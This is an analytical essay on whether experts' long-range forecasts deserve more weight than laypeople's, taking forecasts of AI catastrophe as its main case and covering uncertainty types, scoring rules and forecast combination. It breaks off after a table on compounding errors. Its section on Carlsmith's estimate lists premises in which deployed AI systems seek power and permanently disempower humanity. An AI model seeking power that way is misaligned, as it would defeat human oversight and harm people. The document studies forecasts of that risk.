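# Do experts deserve more weight than laypeople in long-range forecasts that rest on many assumptions?

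## The argument for treating expert and lay forecasts alike

Most people give expert forecasts more weight than lay ones, usually with good reason, but forecasts that look many decades ahead have no track record to justify this. A cardiologist who estimates the odds of surviving an operation has watched hundreds of operations, and the hospital records the deaths. But if a researcher estimates the probability of something happening by 2100, few people now working will be there to check the answer, and the event may have no close precedent.

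Forecasts of AI catastrophe (mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control caused by AI) are a much-debated case. Researchers and executives use the shorthand p(doom) for their best guess at the probability that AI causes such a disaster. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), wrote that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. If so, it is fair to ask why an AI researcher's estimate should count for more than anyone else's.

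It is easy to confuse whether experts' forecasts are more accurate at this range with whether an outsider could tell and whether policy should use those forecasts. The answers can differ, since an expert might be more accurate than the public but have no way to show it.

### Tarar's argument

Zed Tarar (2023), a US diplomat, argues in a few sentences of *Red-teaming existential risk from AI* for giving expert and lay opinion equal weight. To red-team a position is to attack it in search of weak points. Tarar wrote the post late that year for the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

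His central comparison is medical. People should trust a physician over an eight-year-old on what an MRI scan shows, he writes, but they may want to weigh the two equally on a coming apocalypse. His reason is that questions which reach past the next decade, and which need several assumptions to be true, pass from epistemic to aleatory uncertainty, "from the theoretically knowable to the unknowable". Laid out in steps, the argument has four premises:

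1. The accuracy of forecasts decays with distance, and beyond about ten years little of it is left.
2. When such a forecast also needs many assumptions to hold, epistemic uncertainty turns into aleatory uncertainty.
3. Under aleatory uncertainty, expertise gives no advantage.
4. AI catastrophe is a question of this type.

If all four premises hold, an expert's probability of AI catastrophe deserves no more weight than a layperson's. Tarar never states the premise about expertise outright, but he needs it, because the fact that a question is unknowable affects how to weight forecasts only if it also eliminates experts' advantage.

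His time limit is less exact than the figure of ten years suggests. He accepts forecasts of 12 months and even five years, but holds that beyond five years accuracy is so hard to estimate that a forecast is almost useless for policy. In a forum comment, Tarar names five years as the limit and adds that he sees little evidence that anyone beats random chance beyond a certain horizon. These claims differ, because a forecast may be accurate even if nobody can estimate its accuracy. Only the claim about chance, if true, would mean that experts no longer forecast better than laypeople.

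Tarar argues that AI catastrophe fits the pattern because most of the scenarios assume that superintelligence is possible, escapes human control, is centralised, becomes agentic (able to pursue goals on its own) and decides to destroy humanity. Such a forecast is conjunctive, meaning that it comes true only if every assumption holds. In his comments he contrasts it with an asteroid strike, since astronomers know that such strikes happen and can observe the asteroid through a telescope. This example weakens his own ten-year limit, because an astronomer can predict the path of many asteroids decades ahead and a layperson can't. His argument therefore has to rest mostly on the assumptions, since a long time horizon alone doesn't put experts and laypeople on an equal footing.

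Two further claims support the argument. The first, which Tarar makes citing Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his long studies of expert prediction, is that domain experts consistently overestimate the risks that come from their own field. That can be tested only on forecasts old enough to score. If it is true, it fits badly with the rest of the argument, because an expert whose estimates are reliably too high is still informative. A reader who learns the size of the bias can subtract it, which would be impossible if the estimates had no connection with the truth. Tarar accepts in the comments that such errors can be corrected, saying of experts who misforecast existential risk that "we can adjust for that too".

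His other supporting claim concerns base rates, or how often events of a given kind have happened in a chosen set of past cases. Humanity has never gone extinct, so the base rate of human extinction is zero, and Tarar concludes that any estimate of the threat from technology should start from zero. He admits that the past is a limited guide.

### What the commenters said

One commenter pointed out that the count of past human extinctions had to be zero, since people could only look back and count if humanity had survived. Tarar answered that an estimate still needs some basis in history, and offered a one in 87,000 chance of extinction in any given year, a figure he took from a paper the commenter had linked. Over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, that comes to about 0.09%.

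Zero would not work as a starting point in any case. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. Someone who started at zero would keep that estimate even while watching the catastrophe begin. Forecasters who face an event with no past cases often use Laplace's rule of succession instead, which puts the chance at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* trials without the event. For the roughly two thousand centuries that *Homo sapiens* has existed, it gives about 0.05% a century. Both figures come from a past without advanced AI, so they can serve as little more than a floor to reason from.

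Another commenter agreed with Tarar about humility over long horizons and noted that skilled forecasters do put the risk below the experts' figure, but said that an extinction risk of around 1% would still deserve attention and further investigation. The commenter disliked Tarar's use of motivated reasoning and general gloom about the future to explain why clever people believe in AI catastrophe, arguing that bias affects optimists just as much and so gives no reason to move the estimate in either direction. The commenter also accused Tarar of conflating whether the worry is valid with how policy should respond. Tarar conceded the logic of these points and said that his real objection was to the policies, a dispute that forecasting accuracy alone can't settle.

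Some commenters objected, but one largely agreed with the post. That commenter blamed the high estimates on subtle groupthink and poor handling of probabilities for speculative events, but still thought misuse of AI could well kill people. None of the commenters discussed the word "aleatory", though the whole argument depends on it.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

In *The Emergence of Probability* (1975), the philosopher Ian Hacking traced the distinction Tarar borrows to the middle of the seventeenth century, when the modern idea of probability appeared with two sides. One concerns how strongly the evidence supports a belief, and the other how often a chance device, such as a die, lands a given way. Engineers still use both. Hickey and Langley (2023), in *A Method for Probabilistic Analysis in Structural Dynamics*, associate aleatory uncertainty with long-run frequency and treat epistemic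 uncertainty as subjective.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more information or better models could reduce it. For example, an unread MRI scan already either shows a tumour or doesn't, but the patient doesn't know which. Expertise clearly helps here, because a radiologist can reduce the patient's uncertainty by reading the scan.

Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, and it remains even when the probabilities are known. Before a fair die is thrown, for example, a professor of statistics and an eight-year-old who knows the die is fair will both give a six one chance in six, and neither can do better. Tarar's argument is sound at its core, because expertise cannot improve a forecast when chance is the only uncertainty left.

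Tarar treats "aleatory" as another word for "unknowable", contrary to standard usage. But the die's probabilities are among the best known there are. *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* describes an emerging consensus among engineers that ordinary probability theory suits aleatory uncertainty well, and that epistemic uncertainty may need some other method. Tarar's own example of sound forecasting, the actuarial table, deals largely with aleatory uncertainty. An actuary can't predict which policyholders will die next year but can closely estimate how many will, and most laypeople would get that number wrong.

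So even when a process is random, someone has to know the odds. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of wind on a building. The gusts are random, but engineers estimate their long-term statistics from past records. A model of the randomness is therefore itself epistemic, as Li and colleagues stress, and it improves with more data. The die is a slightly misleading example because its odds are known in advance, unlike those of wind, war or technological change.

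Tarar can be read more generously. *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) defines uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and as aleatory otherwise. Chabridon (2020), citing the paper in lecture slides, calls the label more a matter of the analyst's choice than of nature. On this reading, a distant question could turn aleatory simply because nobody sees how to learn more about it. That would justify Tarar's use of the term but weaken the argument, since a convention about modelling can't show that experts know no more than laypeople. The reading also fits poorly with Tarar's list of assumptions, because whether superintelligence is possible at all looks much more like the unread scan than like the die.

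Professionals who make long-range estimates tend to consider both kinds of uncertainty. In the United States, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee set out a method for estimating earthquake risk, and the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* describes treating the two kinds separately as a fundamental part of that method. The committee wanted analysts to show users the full epistemic uncertainty, and much of its guidance concerns how to elicit and combine experts' judgments about it. Earthquakes far in the future are still a matter for seismologists, who report how much they don't know.

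In practice, it is hard to separate uncertainty due to chance from epistemic uncertainty, which is due to lack of knowledge. PNNL, a US government laboratory, calls this ambiguity well recognised in the risk analysis of nuclear plants, and mentions the view that it is unimportant so long as it leaves the insights for decision-makers unchanged. With AI, the ambiguity can change those insights a great deal. Suppose someone puts the risk from a powerful AI system at 5%. If the 5% is a separate risk each year, the chance of disaster within sixty years is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If it expresses doubt about whether the system is lethal or harmless, which is a fixed fact, the total stays at 5% however many years go by. A commenter on *The role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that compounding the risk in this way is valid only under fairly specific conditions.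 The commenter added that epistemic doubt can also raise the total, because anyone who starts from the fixed-fact model and then admits some chance that the yearly-risk model is right has to raise the estimate.

Tarar seems to mean deep uncertainty, in which the probabilities themselves are unknown or disputed. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. Many writers still call the latter Knightian uncertainty. John Maynard Keynes drew the same distinction in a 1937 article. He considered the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead uncertain, but not roulette. "We simply do not know," he wrote of the uncertain cases. A war in 2075 is a modern example, because no table gives its odds and informed people would disagree widely about them.

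Replacing "aleatory" with "deep" corrects the misused term in Tarar's argument, but the conclusion no longer follows easily from the die example. The professor and the child predict the die equally well because both already know everything relevant. A historian and a child would predict a war in 2075 equally well only if nothing the historian knows were relevant. That might be true, but it does not follow from the definition of deep uncertainty.

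### Forecasters, weights and scores

Tarar compares a physician with an eight-year-old, an extremely wide gap in expertise. Most evidence on forecasting concerns narrower gaps, so this report distinguishes four groups. A domain expert has professional knowledge of the subject, such as a machine-learning researcher asked about AI. A generalist is an educated forecaster who specializes in another field, such as an economist asked about AI. A superforecaster is someone selected for proven accuracy on short-range questions, whatever their field. A layperson is a member of the public with neither professional knowledge nor a forecasting record.

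Studies often compare only two of the four groups. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports a tournament with 169 forecasters that compared superforecasters with domain experts on threats to humanity over the next century. This comparison can show whether a strong record on short-range questions is worth as much as knowledge of the subject, but it doesn't measure how well the public forecasts. Even if superforecasters match the experts, laypeople may still do much worse than either.

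A forecast's weight is its share of the average when several forecasts are combined. If an expert puts AI catastrophe at 10% and a layperson puts it at 1%, giving the expert weight *w* makes the combined forecast *w* × 10% + (1 − *w*) × 1%. Equal weights give 5.5%, and a weight of 0.8 on the expert gives 8.2%. A weight of 1 on the expert is deference, in which the layperson adopts the expert's 10%. Equal weighting still takes experts into account, since a layperson at 1% who took Tarar's physician and child literally would have to move up to 5.5%. Tarar also wants readers to dismiss long-range forecasts in which confidence is low, which is a stronger demand than equal weight.

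Weighting forecasters by their record requires a way to score probabilities. The usual one is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in 1950. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

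In a hypothetical example, three forecasters estimate the chance of a coup within the year in each of ten countries, and two of the countries have one. Ana knows only that about one in five such countries has a coup, so she gives each a 20% chance. Ben picks out four unstable countries, including the two that have coups, and gives those four a 50% chance each and the other six 0%. Carla picks out the same four, but she is an alarmist and gives them 90% each and the others 10%.

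| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 50% for four, 0% for six | 0 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Carla | 90% for four, 10% for six | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Ana and Ben are both well calibrated, since a fifth of her 20% forecasts and half of his 50% forecasts came true. Resolution is skill at giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Ana has no resolution, while Ben and Carla have the same amount because they sorted the countries identically. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score equals the calibration error, minus the resolution, plus a term for how uncertain the events were to begin with (here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16). Each row of the table follows this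 formula.

Carla is the kind of expert Tarar complains about, well informed but much too worried. She scores worse than Ana, who knows nothing about any particular country. But a reader who knew Carla's habits could treat her 90% as 50% and her 10% as 0%, and do as well as Ben. Overestimation alone is therefore a reason to correct an expert's numbers. Giving experts and laypeople equal weight is justified only if the expert's forecasts have no more resolution than the layperson's.

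A single outcome can't settle whether experts or laypeople better judged the risk of AI catastrophe. If no catastrophe has happened by 2100, a forecast of 10% will get a Brier score of 0.01 and a forecast of 1% will get 0.0001. Lower scores are better, so the 1% forecast will be rated more accurate even if 10% was the better reading of the evidence at the time.

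## Theory: what unpredictability does to the value of knowledge

Tarar's third premise is that expertise gives no advantage under aleatory uncertainty. This is true of a fair die, but most questions about the future mix chance with something that one forecaster can estimate better than another. The weight the better forecaster deserves then depends on the size of each forecaster's errors in estimating that part, not on the amount of chance.

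### Why the noise drops out

Suppose an agronomist and a layperson both forecast a region's wheat harvest. Part of the outcome is knowable, namely what the soil, seed and acreage would yield in average weather. The rest is the effect of that year's weather, which neither of them can foresee. Write *q* for the knowable part and call the rest noise:

harvest = *q* + noise

Each forecaster estimates *q* and misses by some error. Assume for now that both errors average zero over many forecasts, and that they are independent of each other and of the weather. Let *E* be the variance (the average squared size) of the expert's error, *L* the variance of the layperson's error and *N* the variance of the noise. If the expert's forecast gets weight *w* and the layperson's gets 1 − *w*, the combined forecast has a mean squared error of

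*w*²*E* + (1 − *w*)²*L* + *N*

The last term doesn't contain *w*, so noise adds the same amount to the error whatever the weights are. Minimising the other two terms gives the expert's best weight:

*w* = *L* / (*E* + *L*)

The expert's weight is the layperson's error variance divided by the sum of the two error variances. Economists have long used this method. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces it to Bates and Granger, who in 1969 weighted two forecasts to minimise the variance of the combined error.

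If the expert's error variance is 1 and the layperson's is 4, the layperson's typical error is twice as large. The expert's best weight is then 0.8, whether the noise variance is 1 or 100.

| Noise variance | Expert's best weight | Error with best weights | Error with equal weights | Saving from best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.25 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 100.8 | 101.25 | 0.4% |

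Equal weights add the same 0.45 to the error in both rows, so they are still wrong in the wild climate. But the right weights cut the error there by less than half a percent, and a reader might reasonably stop caring about them, which is a fair point in Tarar's favour.

Yes-or-no events work the same way. If an event's true probability is *p* and a forecaster says *f*, the expected Brier score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term is the noise, which is the same for every forecaster. When *p* is 10%, a forecaster who says 10% can expect a score of 0.09 and one who says 50% can expect 0.25, even though neither knows whether the event will happen. Philosophers who deny that a one-off event has a true probability can read *p* as the best estimate anyone could reach from the evidence available at the time.

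In the die example, the professor and the eight-year-old both have an error variance of zero, so the formula gives the expert a weight of 0/0, which is undefined. Their forecasts are identical, so any weighted average of them is the same. The example therefore doesn't support equal weights over full deference to the professor.

### Noise hides who is better

Noise does make it much harder for an outsider to find out which forecaster to trust. In the wheat example, the layperson's squared error exceeds the expert's by 3 on average in either climate. If all the errors follow a bell curve, that gap reaches twice its standard error after about 24 independent forecasts when the noise variance is 1, and after about 900 when it is 100. Few people have 900 scored forecasts, and forecasts about the distant future tend to depend on the same few developments, so they aren't independent.

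Economists call a version of this problem the forecast combination puzzle. When they combine forecasts using weights estimated from past data, the combination often does worse than a plain average. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) cites an explanation by Smith and Wallis (2009), who showed that when the best weights are close to equal, the errors in estimating them can exceed the benefit of using them.

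That explanation wouldn't apply to a large gap in expertise. In the wheat example, a weight that differs from the best one by *d* adds 5*d*² to the error, so any weight on the expert between 0.5 and 1 beats equal weights. Someone who is sure the agronomist knows more, but has no idea how much more, can safely pick 0.7. However, *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) cites growing evidence that the puzzle also arises when the best weights are unequal, so a plain average may be a sensible default more often than Smith and Wallis's explanation implies.

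An outsider with no evidence about who forecasts better might therefore reasonably weight everyone equally. The reason would be that the outsider doesn't know the forecasters' error variances, not that the outcome is largely chance. A track record or other evidence of skill could remedy that ignorance.

### What does change the weights

An expert's errors may grow faster than a layperson's as the forecast horizon lengthens. Suppose an agronomist's error variance starts at 1 and rises by 0.3 a year, while a layperson's stays at 4. After ten years the variances are equal, so the two forecasts deserve equal weight. After twenty years the agronomist's variance is 7, and the best weight on the agronomist's forecast has fallen to 0.36. This could happen if the agronomist relies on details that go out of date while the layperson uses a crude rule that never depended on them. But the weight falls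 below one half only if the agronomist doesn't notice that the details are out of date, because an agronomist who noticed could switch to the crude rule too.

Ignorance that both forecasters share has no such effect. If neither knows that a new wheat disease is coming, both forecasts are off by the same extra amount, and the best weight on the agronomist stays at 0.8. Uncertainty about the disease is epistemic, since a good enough laboratory might have found it, but it affects the weights no more than the weather does. The weights therefore depend on how much more one forecaster knows than the other, not on Tarar's shift from epistemic to aleatory uncertainty.

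Bias that experts share can greatly reduce the weight they deserve. If every agronomist overestimates by 2, the best weight on a single agronomist falls from 0.8 to 0.44, unless the reader can correct for the bias. Averaging cancels random errors but leaves the shared bias, so with a hundred biased agronomists and a hundred unbiased laypeople, the best weight on the agronomists' average is about 0.01. This result depends heavily on the assumption that laypeople are unbiased, and a public that reads the same headlines probably has a shared bias of its own. Still, the example shows why Tarar's complaint that experts exaggerate the risks of their own field is worth taking seriously. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, similarly expected specialists in nuclear proliferation to see a high risk of proliferation,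 partly because experts have career incentives to exaggerate the value of what they know.

The last assumption to relax is independence. If *C* is the covariance of the two errors (their correlation times the two standard deviations), the expert's best weight becomes

*w* = (*L* − *C*) / (*E* + *L* − 2*C*)

With a correlation of 0.5 in the wheat example, *C* is 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1, and the weight is 3/3, so the expert gets all of it. This happens when the layperson has read the agronomist's forecast in a newspaper and slightly garbled it. The lay forecast then contains the agronomist's error plus some more, so averaging it in can only make the result worse. Lay opinion is most useful when formed without listening to experts, which is hard to arrange on a subject that is in the news every day.

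### Which knowledge decays

Whether experts keep their advantage at long range depends on what kind of knowledge gave it to them. Suppose a lake's level drifts back towards a long-run average. Each year it keeps 0.9 of its deviation from that average, and chance events (a wet winter, a dry summer) push it up or down. After *h* years, 0.9 to the power *h* of today's deviation is left, and today's level explains 0.9 to the power 2*h* of the variance in the level *h* years ahead.

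| Years ahead | Variance that today's level explains | Share of a mistake about the average that enters the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 10% |
| 5 | 35% | 41% |
| 10 | 12% | 65% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 93% |

An angler who measured the lake this morning therefore has an excellent basis for predicting its level next year, but almost none for predicting its level in 25 years. So far, this agrees with Tarar's first premise.

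The last column of the table shows that knowledge of the average, by contrast, matters more the further ahead the forecast is. Suppose the lake averages 10 metres but the angler believes it averages 14. Next year's forecast will be only 0.4 metres too high, since it depends mostly on this morning's measurement. The forecast for ten years ahead will be 2.6 metres too high, and the one for 25 years ahead 3.7 metres. A hydrologist who has never seen the lake but has worked out its average from rainfall and drainage would forecast less accurately than the angler at first and much more accurately later on. If forecasting contests mostly use questions that resolve within a year, they will mostly reward knowledge of current conditions, like the angler's.

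Tetlock and colleagues make the same distinction in world politics. An expert on nuclear weapons may have case-specific knowledge, such as satellite photos of North Korean reactors, or durable knowledge of cause and effect, such as how centrifuges enrich uranium. They compare the durable kind to structural engineering. An engineer can't predict when a house will slide down a hill, but can say how fast the risk rises with the slope's steepness, the soil type and the depth of the foundations. They later tested this idea on forecasts up to 25 years old.

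The lake is an easy case because its average doesn't change. If someone builds a dam, the old average becomes useless, and the hydrologist keeps an advantage only if they understand dams. Advanced AI has no long-run average to look up, so any durable knowledge has to come from theory or from comparison with other technologies. We can't learn from the model whether AI researchers have such knowledge.

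### The case for radical unpredictability

Some writers hold that very little knowledge remains useful in long-range forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues call them radical sceptics, and cite Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, and the political economist Mark Blyth among those who think long-range forecasting is impossible. The sceptics base their argument on chaos and path dependence.

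In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every day, a weather service that measures today's conditions a thousand times more precisely than an amateur can forecast only about ten days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Enormous gains in knowledge therefore extend forecasts very little, and the service will never be able to predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year. But it can still know the climate, such as how often it rains in that place in July.

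Path dependence limits experts more, because it can remove the long-run average. For example, an urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The early draws largely determine the final mix, and the share of red balls is equally likely to end up anywhere from 0 to 100%. Someone who understands this process can't predict the final share, but they can say there is a 10% chance that more than 90% of the balls will be red. Someone who expects the colours to balance out would put that chance near zero. If technological history resembles the urn, an expert might be no better than a layperson at predicting the outcome but still much better at estimating the odds.

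Taleb argues in *The Black Swan* (2007) that rare and extreme events, which experts' models leave out, shape history more than anything else. If he is right, experts who trust those models could make larger errors than laypeople who don't, and their weight should fall. The cause would be the experts' own mistake, as with the shared bias above. The mean squared error can also become infinite when the noise produces extreme values often enough. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question avoids this problem because *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than 0.25.

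None of these mechanisms alone makes expert and lay forecasts equally good. Long-range forecasts are equally good only if the expert's estimate of *q* or *p* is no closer to the truth than the layperson's. Tetlock and colleagues treat this as the null hypothesis, which old forecasts can confirm or refute.

### How predictable social life has proved

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to measure how much of social life is predictable in practice. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, they split success into skill and luck. They measured predictive accuracy with R², the share of the variance in outcomes that the forecasts explain. Perfect forecasts score 1, and forecasting the average every time scores 0.

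They chose Twitter because its data are about as good as social data get. They tried to predict how many retweets a link would receive, using only what was known when the user posted it. They trained their models on tweets from the first three weeks of February 2015 and tested them on the last week, with 852 million tweets in all. Models using only facts about the content had an R² below 0.05, even when those facts included how well the same link had done before. Models using basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, reached almost 0.2. Adding the user's past success raised this to 0.42, or 0.48 for the tweets with the fullest information, and further data hardly improved it.

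Martin and colleagues suspected that much of the remaining variance was chance, but they couldn't rule out that some unrecorded fact would have explained it. So they simulated a network of 7 million users in which they knew exactly how contagious each post was and who had started it. With this knowledge, predictions had an R² of 0.93 when all posts were equally contagious, but only 0.60 when contagiousness varied by 15% between posts. The simulation greatly simplifies Twitter, and the exact figures depend on the model of contagion. But it shows that chance can limit how accurately even a forecaster who knows everything knowable beforehand can predict.

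The same study shows how much knowledge can improve forecasts below that limit. On Twitter, someone who judged links by their content would have done barely better than someone who always predicted the average, while someone who knew the users' records would have explained over 40% of the variance. In one simulation, R² was 0.8 when the forecaster's estimate of contagiousness was typically off by 20%, and below 0.6 when it was off by 30%. Martin and colleagues present this as bad news for prediction, since real knowledge is never perfect. It is also a reason to prefer the forecaster with the smaller error, unless both are so far off that neither can predict anything.

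Predictions also improve once events are under way. Cheng (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, found that the growth of photo-sharing cascades on Facebook became more predictable as more early shares came in. Martin and colleagues regard this as a different and easier task, because forecasters who have seen early results don't need to know why something succeeds. Still, the finding suggests that knowledge can regain value later in a long-range question, when people who follow the subject closely notice the first signs of an outcome.

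Individual lives seem harder to predict than tweets. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams of researchers predicted six outcomes, including layoffs and evictions, for families in a long-running American study. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that the organisers scored the predictions against data the teams had never seen. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) found that the best entries explained only about a fifth of the variance for the two most predictable outcomes and about a twentieth for the other four, barely beating a simple model with four variables picked by a domain expert. These R² values aren't strictly comparable across outcomes, partly because some events were much rarer than others (6% of families faced eviction and 21% a layoff). For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock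 and colleagues interviewed 40 families to learn where the unpredictability comes from, and they suggest that its origins may apply broadly.

Martin's study and the Challenge support Tarar's view that many social outcomes are mostly unpredictable, even with excellent data. But neither looked decades ahead or tested whether laypeople would have predicted those outcomes as well as experts.

### How people respond to seeming randomness

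People appear to rely on experts less when a question seems random. *Investor Behavior Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* reports that investors who see the stock market as more knowable are more likely to seek expert guidance. This tendency may also explain why Tarar's argument would appeal to many readers.

Fox and Ülkümen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, argue that people intuitively distinguish uncertainty about facts from uncertainty due to chance. Their opening example is the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Barack Obama put the odds that bin Laden was there at 55/45, and he also knew that a sound operation could fail through bad luck. Fox and Ülkümen stress that one question can involve both kinds of uncertainty, as the success of the raid did. Even young children seem to tell them apart. The paper describes an experiment in which children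 aged four to six used trays to catch a block that would fall from an orange or a green door, depending on its colour. Most children put a tray under each door if the experimenter hadn't yet drawn the block, but picked a single door if the experimenter had drawn it and kept it hidden.

In each of the four studies in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* (Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen, 2017), people gave probabilities further from 50% when a question seemed more knowable.

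| Participants | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 150 college basketball fans | How knowable each fan thought the games were | 3.7 percentage points further from 50% per step on a seven-point scale |
| 205 online workers | The topic, from the size of oceans to football matches | Correlation of 0.91 between knowability and distance from 50% across 12 topics |
| 199 online workers | Whether they compared two cities' temperatures over a year or on one arbitrary day | 4.8 points further from 50% for the whole year |
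| 100 students | Whether an earlier task told them to find a pattern or to guess | 2.9 points further from 50% after looking for a pattern |

The evidence that perception alone causes this is weaker than the table suggests. A city's average temperature over a year really is easier to predict than its temperature on one day, so the online workers had good reason to be more confident about it. The student experiment avoids this problem, but its effect was less than twice its standard error, and the students who had looked for patterns didn't reliably rate the later questions as more knowable. A small demonstration with 75 fans of professional basketball isolates perception better, because the game stayed the same and only a reminder that results vary was added. Fans gave the Chicago Bulls a 72% chance of beating the Detroit Pistons when the question mentioned one game, but 63% when it also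 listed two other dates on which the teams would meet.

Seeing a question as knowable did not make people reliably more or less accurate overall. In the three studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues could score, Brier scores showed no clear trend, because better resolution offset worse calibration. Among the college fans, the quarter of judgments rated most knowable had a resolution of 0.070, against 0.039 for the quarter rated least knowable, but their calibration error was 0.008 against 0.002. Confidence helped on easy questions, which most people got right, and hurt on hard ones, which most got wrong. If questions about the distant future are among the hard ones, Tarar's advice to think of them as random could well improve people's calibration. But it would do this for both experts and laypeople, so it gives no reason to weight them equally.

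Unpredictability might also affect how experts should present their forecasts. Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023), in *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, asked 299 people to choose between an adviser who predicted that an investment would be worth $6,000 in ten years and one who predicted $5,000 to $7,000. The more random people thought the return was, the more they favoured the adviser who gave a range. The same held for climate projections and contractors' bids, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.43. Giving a single figure for the risk of AI catastrophe may therefore make experts less credible to people who think the question is unknowable.

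Tannenbaum and colleagues also found signs that perceived knowability matters most for people who think they know a lot about the subject, though they call this result tentative. If it holds for professionals, two AI researchers with the same evidence could give quite different probabilities of catastrophe only because one thinks the outcome is knowable and the other thinks it is a matter of luck.

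## Theory: how errors build up through a chain of assumptions

The agronomist and the angler each had to estimate a single quantity. A conjunctive forecast needs a probability for each assumption, and a mistake in any of them carries through to the final figure. Expertise is therefore more valuable when the list of assumptions is long, provided the expert knows something about most of them. Tarar instead takes a long list as a reason to stop distinguishing experts from laypeople.

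### Carlsmith's six premises

Under the product rule, the probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. If a train has a 20% chance of running late, and a passenger on a late train has a 50% chance of missing a connection, the chance of both is 10%. Using the probability of a missed connection across all trips, instead of only those with a late train, would give the wrong answer. If that probability were 12%, multiplying it by 20% would give 2.4%, about a quarter of the right answer.

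In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to the question of whether humanity would permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070. He loosely defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation, so it need not kill everyone. Two years later, a group of superforecasters went through the same premises.

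| Premise (each assumes those above it) | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build powerful AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
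| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith rounded his product to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises. In 2021 his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations came to mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises.

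Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, recruited the superforecasters, and Open Philanthropy paid for the project. Some of them had expertise in AI. All of them first worked alone, then challenged each other, and made their last updates in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reports that they gave a 1% probability that every premise in the chain was true.

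The superforecasters' combined probability for the first three premises was twice Carlsmith's. But they gave the next premise, disempowerment, only a 5% chance, an eighth of his 40%. They also doubted that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, though Carlsmith regards that as largely a question of ethics and was less inclined to defer to them on it.

The superforecasters' 1% is five times the product of their medians. This isn't necessarily an error, because the median of individual products can differ from the product of the medians. Suppose three people each judge two premises. One gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, another 10% and 90%, and the third 10% and 10%. Their individual products are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median product is 9%. But the median probability for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is only 1%.

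Carlsmith moved his estimate a little towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to defer to their numbers on long-range questions, where they have less of a track record. But he accepted that if higher estimates from them would have raised his own, their lower ones should reduce it.

### What a small error at each step does

Suppose a layperson's probability is wrong by a factor of 1.5 at each of six steps, for example 30% where the right figure is 20%. If all six errors point the same way, the final figure is wrong by a factor of 1.5⁶, or about 11. Someone with a generally gloomy view of technology might make such errors.

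If the errors are independent, some are too high and some too low, so they partly cancel. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the typical total of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. If six assumptions are multiplied together and each is typically off by a factor of 1.5, the result is typically off by a factor of 1.5 to the power √6, or about 2.7.

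| Forecaster | All errors point the same way | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong by 1.5 at every step | 11.4 | 2.7 |
| Wrong by 1.2 at two steps and 1.5 at four | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Wrong by 1.2 at every step | 3.0 | 1.6 |

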